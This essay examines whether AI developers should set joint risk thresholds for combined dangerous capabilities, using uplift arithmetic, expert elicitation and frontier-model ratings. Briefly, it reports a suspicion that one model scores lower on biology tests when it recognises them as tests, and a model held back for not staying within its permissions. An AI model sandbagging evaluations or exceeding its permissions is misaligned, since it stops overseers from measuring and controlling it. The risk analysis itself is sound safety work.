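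A finer estimate has to come from experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early risk models must rely heavily on structured expert judgement, as the American nuclear regulator does for power plants, until tests exist that closely resemble each step of an attack. Breaking an attack into steps also helps to find bottlenecks. The paper's example is an attacker who must move through a large body of code and would very probably fail without AI.

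The most detailed attempt so far is the set of nine cyber models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They cover attacks ranging from deceptive emails sent by hobbyists to espionage by the most capable states. For each, the researchers estimated risk in dollars a year from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Seven of the nine models gave a higher total risk with the AI available at the time than without it, and all four factors contributed to the increase across the scenarios. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

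They have good reasons for this advice. Nine security experts gave estimates for one of the risk models, in two rounds with a discussion in between. The researchers also had AI models play the part of experts, to estimate many more factors than the human panel could. The simulated experts' estimates were close to the human ones for the chance of success at each step, but often lower for the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage. Their total risk was lower too, and the gap grew as the test problems became harder. If the human experts are right, a developer who relied on the simulated ones would place the line too high, and the error would be largest for the most capable AI models. Jackson and colleagues add that using AI models to estimate the danger of AI models is partly circular.

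Some of the attacks in the nine risk models cross domains. One consists of deceiving employees by email, and another includes phishing to gain access, so both require persuasion. But the researchers found no suitable test of social engineering (getting people to give access or information by deceiving them). They therefore based the estimates on the two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench, and assumed that hacking ability gives some indication of the rest. If a new AI model were much more persuasive than the last one but no better at hacking, the risk models would give the same risk for both.

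The starting list of attack types for the cyber models came from Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), who analysed attempts to use AI in real attacks, and from incident records from Google's Threat Intelligence Group and the security company Mandiant. The list has seven types, all within cyber, including phishing, malware and attacks that overload a service. The researchers had to extend it because a type such as phishing is only one step of an attack. Security specialists share a detailed catalogue of attack steps, MITRE ATT&CK, which sorts them into 14 tactics. According to Jackson and colleagues, no equivalent exists for CBRN, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Anyone modelling an operation that crosses domains would therefore have fine detail for the cyber steps and much rougher guesses for the others.

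Since nobody can check such a model against real catastrophes, Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models on different assumptions and comparing them. Models that disagree about the yearly damage may still agree on which of two safeguards is better, which is enough to choose between them. But the position of a joint line depends on the level of risk, so agreement on the ranking of safeguards is not enough to set it.

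### How errors grow when steps multiply

The laboratory trial with novices shows roughly how precise a good measurement currently is. Its estimated uplift for a typical task was about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Suppose a developer had results like this for three steps in three different domains.

The best estimate of the total uplift is 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 2.7. If the errors move together, so that all three results are too high or all are too low, the total could be anywhere from 0.4 to 18. This might well happen, for example if volunteers in every trial were less determined than real attackers. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the range is roughly 0.9 to 8. The limit of 3 lies inside both ranges.

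If the trial's range covers 95 per cent of the probability, and the errors follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, the chance that any one uplift really exceeds 3 is about 1 per cent. The chance that the product of the three uplifts exceeds 3 is about 45 per cent, whether or not the errors are correlated. Evidence that is good enough to clear each domain separately is therefore not good enough to clear the combination.

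Larger trials would reduce random error. Precision usually improves with the square root of the number of participants. For a model with a true total uplift of 2, a developer would need about 1,100 people in each domain, instead of the trial's 153, to have a 50% chance of showing that the total is below 3. But larger trials don't reduce an error that all the trials share, such as the error that arises when volunteers try less hard than attackers would.

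Testing the whole operation avoids multiplying the errors, but the uplift is nearly impossible to measure if success without AI is very rare. If the operation succeeds once in a thousand attempts without AI, almost nobody in the control group will finish. A developer could start volunteers at an easier point or give them some of the results in advance, but would then have to work out how much easier this made the task.

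Raman and colleagues describe two ways to compare an uncertain result with a threshold. A developer can check whether the average estimate is below the threshold or whether the upper end of the range is. In the example, the average of 2.7 is below the threshold, but the upper end, at 8 or 18, is above it. For a single domain, both the average and the upper end are below 3, so the two checks give the same result.

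### How many combinations need a line?

With n domains, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 combinations of two or more. That is 11 for four domains and 57 for six, and each additional domain roughly doubles the number.

Testing every combination would produce many false alarms. Suppose a developer tests eleven combinations, none of them dangerous, and each test independently has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.95¹¹, or 43 per cent. With 57 combinations it is 95 per cent. The real figures would probably be lower, because many combinations share a domain, so an error in one result would affect several of them at once.

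The usual correction is to require stronger evidence from each test. With eleven tests, the developer could lower the false-alarm rate for each to about 0.45 per cent, which keeps the overall rate below 5 per cent. But a test that had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real danger would then have only about a 45 per cent chance. Restoring the 80 per cent chance would take nearly twice as many participants in every test.

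The logarithmic rule needs less testing, because four measured uplifts are enough to calculate the totals for all eleven combinations. If no uplift is below 1 and the same limit applies everywhere, the total for all four domains is at least as high as any other, so the developer need only check that one. The drawback is that the rule may flag a model because of a combination that no plausible attack uses. For example, a model with an uplift of 1.4 in each of four domains has a total of 3.8, although the total for any three is only about 2.7.

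Scenarios provide the missing information. The researchers behind the nine cyber models faced a similar problem. They distinguished five levels of attacker and four groups of targets, which gives 140 possible scenarios even with just the seven attack types on Rodriguez and colleagues' list. They narrowed these down by favouring attacks that have been common in the past and removing unrealistic scenarios (such as hobbyists attacking power stations), scenarios where they expected AI to help very little, and near duplicates.

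Three of these principles carry over to combinations of domains. A developer could drop a combination if nobody can describe an attack that needs every ability in it, if the likely actors could never complete the attack, or if the combination differs little from one already on the list. If three of the eleven combinations remain, the chance of a false alarm falls from 43 to 14 per cent. Past frequency is a poor guide to operations that rarely succeed without AI. Realism is also hard to judge, since a model may make an unrealistic attack realistic. The cyber researchers partly allowed for this by modelling the same attack against small and large targets, to see whether AI lets an attacker reach better-defended ones. A developer could model a break-in with and without a step that requires persuasion.

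A shorter list may underestimate the risk. Jackson and colleagues warn that a risk model built on selected scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk, whereas setting a threshold requires an upper bound or a worst case. A list of three combinations therefore supports the claim that an AI model is dangerous much better than the claim that it is safe.

### Must a combination be shown dangerous or shown safe?

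The evidence about a combination of capabilities will often be too weak to show whether it is dangerous, so the result depends on the burden of proof. When the evidence is unclear, the developer clears the model if somebody must show that the combination is dangerous, but the model is flagged if the developer must show that it is safe.

Raman and colleagues prefer an "affirmative" approach, in which a developer presents evidence that its model stays within set limits before anyone is harmed. They favor "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. Wisakanto and colleagues give another reason for caution. A test can show that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because the testers may not have found the right way to bring it out. Test results are therefore lower bounds, and a developer who treats them as the true level will tend to underestimate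 the risk. When capabilities combine, the underestimates for each one multiply.

There are also good arguments against requiring developers to prove that combinations are safe. Proving this for all 57 combinations of six domains may be impossible, and a requirement that no developer can meet amounts to a ban. Most alarms could also be false. Suppose the tests detect a real danger 80 per cent of the time and have a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If one of eleven combinations is dangerous, the developer can expect 0.8 true alarms and 0.5 false ones. If one of 57 is dangerous, the expected number of false alarms rises to 2.8, so nearly four alarms in five would be false. Raman and colleagues accept that it is difficult to argue that a general-purpose model is safe when several capabilities interact. Wisakanto and colleagues note that developers may define the setting narrowly to make the argument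 easier, and that one wrong claim can invalidate the whole argument.

The objection about numbers is strong against a rule that covers every conceivable combination, but much weaker against one that covers only combinations for which somebody has written a plausible scenario, because that list is short and a danger on it is less surprising.

Raman and colleagues raise a different worry, that developers will stop looking for small effects if finding one counts against them. They conclude that a detectable increase in ability should not automatically be intolerable. This is a good reason to reject a rule that forbids any measurable uplift, but not to reject a requirement to prove safety. Suppose a developer measures an uplift of 1.2 in each of three domains, precisely enough to be sure that none exceeds 1.3. The combined uplift is then at most 2.2, so the developer's careful measurement of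 small effects has shown that it is below 3.

A rule that requires proof of danger could let a developer pass a model by testing it badly. If the developer flags a model only when the lower end of the range exceeds 3, the model with three uplifts of 1.4 passes, since its lower end is below 1. Almost any model would pass after a small enough trial, because a smaller trial produces a wider range. If the developer instead flags a model whenever the upper end exceeds 3, poor tests make a flag more likely, so the developer has a reason to improve them.

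The amount of proof required can depend on how bad each mistake would be, so neither side has to prove its case conclusively. If missing a real danger is R times as bad as a false alarm, a developer who wants to minimise expected harm should flag the model when the probability of danger exceeds 1 ÷ (1 + R). If R is 20, the line is at about 5 per cent. The combination with a 45 per cent chance of exceeding the limit is far above that, and the developer should flag it unless it considers a false alarm almost as bad as a missed danger. For a single domain with a 1 per cent chance, it should flag the model only if R is about 100 or more.

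R depends on how much harm a false alarm does, and so on what a flag leads to. R is high if a flag leads to another month of testing and lower if it stops the release of a useful model. Koessler and colleagues count the balance between missed dangers and false alarms among the main choices in setting a tolerable risk, and they favour a wider margin of safety when the harm is severe and irreversible. They also list milder consequences for crossing a limit, such as notifying the board or a regulator, or running more tests.

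When somebody has described a plausible attack and the upper end of the estimated uplift is above the limit, the developer should therefore have to test the combination or protect the model as if it were dangerous. When nobody has described an attack, the burden should fall on whoever believes there is one, and a written scenario is enough to meet it. This gives developers a motive not to think of scenarios, so people outside the company must be able to add them to the list.

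## Would a joint rule change any decision now?

Writing scenarios and testing combinations takes a lot of work that may be unnecessary. AI models tend to get better at everything at once. If a model is moderately good at cyber attack, manipulation and biology, its successor will probably be very good at one of them within a year or so, and the developer will then flag it under the per-domain rule. A joint criterion would only lead the developer to flag a model sooner. The most capable models of late 2026 have also already crossed at least one threshold.

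Much of this argument is correct. Its strength depends on how closely capabilities actually advance together, how many months earlier a joint rule would apply, and which models developers still approve.

### Do abilities rise together?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how different tests rank the same models. The median rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.73, where 1 means that two tests put the models in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. Tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding, agreed almost as well (0.68) as tests of the same kind (0.79).

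Later studies had similar results. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve tests, and a single dimension accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models and ten tests. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, so the second only weakly confirms the first.

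Different tests rank models similarly partly because the models were released at different times. As Epoch AI points out, models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. When Zhu removed the effect of release date, the main factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5 per cent to about 60 per cent. But the sceptic claims that every ability improves over time, and a correlation that comes from time supports that claim. The adjusted figure is more relevant to whether models released in the same month have different strengths.

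They do, to some extent. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, smaller dimension that reflects the strength of Anthropic's Claude models at long tasks with tools and their weakness at vision and mathematics. The weakness in mathematics had gone by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 held first place on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Krakauer (2026) found in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the main dimension explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among those from late 2024 onwards, when developers began to train models to reason at length. The later group had only four models, so the fall could be due to chance.

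Epoch AI offers two explanations for the dominant dimension. Either one underlying ability drives performance on unrelated tasks, or the abilities are separate and developers pay to improve them all because customers want them. Scores look much the same in both cases. But if the abilities are separate, dangerous ones such as persuasion or weapons knowledge will keep pace with coding only when developers train for something similar. The pattern in Claude's scores is slight evidence for separate abilities.

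Zhu's twelve tests cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents, following instructions and professional work. The high correlations make it likely that dangerous abilities rise together, but they don't show it, because none of the tests measures persuasion or help with weapons.

Two OpenAI models released about eleven weeks apart allow a more direct comparison. GPT-6.2 Astra exploited recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Biology scores changed much less. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an independent assessment, records a gain of about three percentage points on a virology test but declines on two other biology tests.

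Other testers disagree about both domains. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that one outside group found large gains in biology and another found no gain in cyber. He suspects the model does worse on biology tests when it recognises them as tests. If he is right, its biology and cyber abilities may have risen more evenly than SecureBio's results suggest.

### How much warning would a joint line give?

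If abilities do rise together, a joint criterion gives more warning, not less. Suppose that the logarithm of uplift grows steadily, and that the developer uses a limit of 3 both for each domain and for the total. The fastest-growing domain reaches its line after 12 months. Write rᵢ for the pace of domain i as a fraction of the leader's pace. After t months, the logarithm of uplift in domain i is rᵢ × (t ÷ 12) × log 3. The logarithms add up to log 3, the joint limit, when

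t = 12 ÷ (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ).

| Pace in the three domains | Month of the single line | Month of the joint line | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 12 | 4 | 8 months |
| 1, 1, 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 months |
| 1, ⅓, 0 | 12 | 9 | 3 months |
| 1, 0, 0 | 12 | 12 | None |

With equal growth, the model's uplift at month 4 is 1.44 in each of the three domains, and these multiply to about 3. In the third row, the uplifts at month 9 are 2.28, 1.32 and 1, which also multiply to about 3. Each of these models eventually crosses a single-domain threshold, as the sceptic says, but a joint rule gives the longest warning when all the abilities rise together and no warning when a model improves in only one domain.

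These are best cases, because they assume that the steps of the attack are independent. If one underlying skill instead decides one attempt in ten, as in an earlier example, three equally growing domains reach a true total uplift of 3 at about month 9, and the warning shrinks from eight months to three. Faster progress also shortens the warning. OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in cyber in seven months. If the single line were reached after seven months instead of twelve, the joint line would come less than five months before it with equal growth, and less than two months before it in the third row.

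Nobody knows the real values of r. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives separate scores for several domains, including cyber, but its method does not let us compare long-term progress across domains.

A few months' notice can be useful. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI described how it was strengthening safeguards and expanding tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It made its first High designation in July. A developer that waits for one domain to cross its threshold also releases models in the meantime. In the equal-growth case, the per-domain rule would let it release a model from month 5, although the combined uplift is already over the limit.

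### Where the leading models stand

OpenAI made that first High designation in biology as a precaution. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to the system card that ConductAtlas reproduces. A High designation in cyber followed in February 2026 with an update to OpenAI's coding model, as The Decoder had reported in advance in *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. In September, GPT-6 Astra became the first model to reach Critical in cyber, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview*.

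The table shows the ratings of two generations of OpenAI models. The first row comes from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card, and the others from its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes.

| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | High | High | Below High |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | High | Critical | Below High |
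| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | High | Critical | High |

Anthropic found that its September 2026 model, Claude Opus 5.5, had reached the company's first level for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher second level. On SecureBio's virology test, the model scores about the same as GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets around 61 per cent. Human experts get 21.6 per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic therefore already treat their best models as dangerous in at least one domain, so a joint criterion would not change the decision to protect them. It could change how strong the protection is, what it covers, and whether less capable models are protected.

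### Four places where the gap remains

The first gap is below OpenAI's Critical level. The GPT-5.6 models are High, but not Critical, in cyber and biology. OpenAI defines a Critical ability as one that creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new kind of threat, with no ready precedent. Two High abilities might together create such a threat, but OpenAI checks for one in each category separately. This matters because OpenAI's framework calls for halting development of a model that reaches Critical in biology until the company has specified adequate safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra is now below Critical in both biology and self-improvement.

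OpenAI is developing four representative scenarios for a more detailed analysis of Critical biological risk, according to passages that Mowshowitz quotes. If one of them included a step that needed cyber ability or persuasion, OpenAI could test a combination of capabilities with little extra work. In cyber there is no higher level left to approach, and Mowshowitz suggests adding a fifth level.

OpenAI has no threshold for persuasion. It studies nuclear and radiological weapons as a research category, also without a High or Critical threshold. When a developer multiplies uplifts, leaving out a domain is the same as giving it an uplift of 1. If a model doubles an attacker's chance of persuading someone, the estimated total uplift is then half the true value. An uplift of 1 is hard to defend for persuasion, since AI models have beaten professional persuaders in text conversations. A joint criterion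 can't correct this error until the developer measures the missing domain.

The third gap concerns smaller models and models whose weights anyone can download. These tend to reach a given level of ability months after the leading models, so they are the most likely to be below every threshold today. The delay can be short. GPT-6.2 Sol, the lighter and cheaper of OpenAI's two new models, succeeded in 50.5 per cent of attempts on the Chrome test, well above the rate for the company's flagship eleven weeks earlier. Other companies don't have OpenAI's methods and would probably need longer. But a company that publishes the weights of a moderately capable model can't add safeguards later if it learns that the abilities combine dangerously. A joint criterion would be most likely to change a decision here, because it could flag the model before an irreversible release.

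A fourth gap remains in models that developers have already flagged and safeguarded. Suppose a model has an uplift of 4 in cyber, 2.5 in persuasion and 1.5 in science, for a total of 4 × 2.5 × 1.5 = 15, and the threshold in each domain is 3. The developer flags the model in cyber and adds safeguards that remove all the cyber uplift. The attacker must now do the cyber step unaided, but persuasion and science still give a total uplift of 2.5 × 1.5 = 3.75. That is over the joint limit, though the per-domain rule requires no safeguards for either ability.

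Safeguards also may not remove all the uplift in the flagged domain. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its biological classifiers switched off, as they may be for trusted users. The model refused only 2.1 per cent of requests for help with evading the screening of DNA orders, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them under similar conditions. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. OpenAI limits each trusted user to an approved domain and use, so a security researcher with fewer cyber restrictions does not get more help with biology. This limit narrows the gap, but it does not affect domains in which the model has no restrictions to begin with.

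### The cost of flagging too much

OpenAI's recent experience gives some idea of how much a flag can delay work. In August 2026 it paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept many projects related to Astra and cyber on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* that staff could not continue until their work met the new requirements. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new safety requirements slow releases.

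OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and its replacement came nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's reason was that the model did not stay well enough within its instructions and permissions, which is a different problem from a dangerous combination of abilities. The case still shows how long a delay a company may accept.

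An unnecessary flag can also hurt users and reduce safety by limiting legitimate research into software flaws. OpenAI admits that the stricter limits on GPT-6.2 restrict some of this research, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted cyber work, Infobae reports. These models can find flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. In one outside evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra discovered a way for a malicious app to read private data on a popular mobile operating system, and the people responsible for the software can now fix it.

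A joint flag also leaves it unclear which teams should act. In the three-step operation, a twofold uplift in each domain gives a total of 8. Removing the uplift in one domain only reduces the total to 4, so the developer has to protect two domains to get below 3, and each team can reasonably argue that the other two should do it. The developer could avoid this by letting one person choose the domains, and that person should start with those where restrictions do the least harm to legitimate users.

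The harm from missing a danger is much harder to estimate. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts on average put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 above 10 per cent if organisations and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe could be, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The highest figure in the published top five was 21.5 per cent, for dangerous capabilities, a single category covering deception, persuasion, weapons development and cyber-offence. These are average opinions, and Saeri and colleagues caution that they are not calibrated frequencies. They also cover every developer and every attacker over five years, so a joint criterion at one company could remove only a small part of the risk.

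By a rough calculation, a joint flag should lead first to a test of the combination, and to a delay only if the test finds a danger. Suppose a flag that delays a release costs the developer and its users $500 million. It pays for itself if it reduces the chance of a $100 billion loss by half a percentage point. If only one such flag in five is correct, that one must reduce the chance by 2.5 points to cover the cost of all five. That is more than a tenth of the experts' whole estimate for dangerous capabilities, which is implausible for a single model. But if a flag leads only to an extra test costing $5 million, one correct flag in five has to reduce the chance by just 0.025 points. Counting deaths as well as money would justify more expensive flags, but fewer would be justified if attackers prefer simple methods and so rarely attempt operations that need several abilities.

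### Why not just lower the existing lines?

A developer could get the same warning by lowering every single-domain threshold to 1.44, as with an equally divided risk budget. Then nobody would have to combine results or decide who is responsible.

With equal growth, the model crosses the lowered lines and the joint line at month 4. In all the other cases in the table, the leading domain reaches 1.44 at month 4, but the total does not reach 3 until later. In the third row, the total uplift at month 4 is only about 1.6, so with lowered lines the developer would flag the model five months too early, and a pure specialist eight months too early. Lowered lines are therefore a good substitute for a joint line if dangerous abilities rise at nearly the same pace, but they flag models much too early if they don't. The test scores of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 suggest that cyber ability can get ahead of biology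 ability, though the testers' disagreements make this uncertain.

An uplift of 1.44 is also very hard to measure. The trial with novices in a biology laboratory could not distinguish an uplift of about 1.4 from no uplift. A joint criterion needs the same measurements, but a developer can sometimes avoid having to detect such a small effect by testing a whole scenario. A lowered threshold always depends on detecting a small effect in one domain.

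In practice, developers have already lowered their thresholds slightly. OpenAI, for example, added protection for its first High model in biology, and for Astra in August, before it was sure that either had reached the threshold. The safety margin this creates covers uncertainty about a single ability. A developer can't count on the margin to cover combinations as well, because that uncertainty may already take up all of it.
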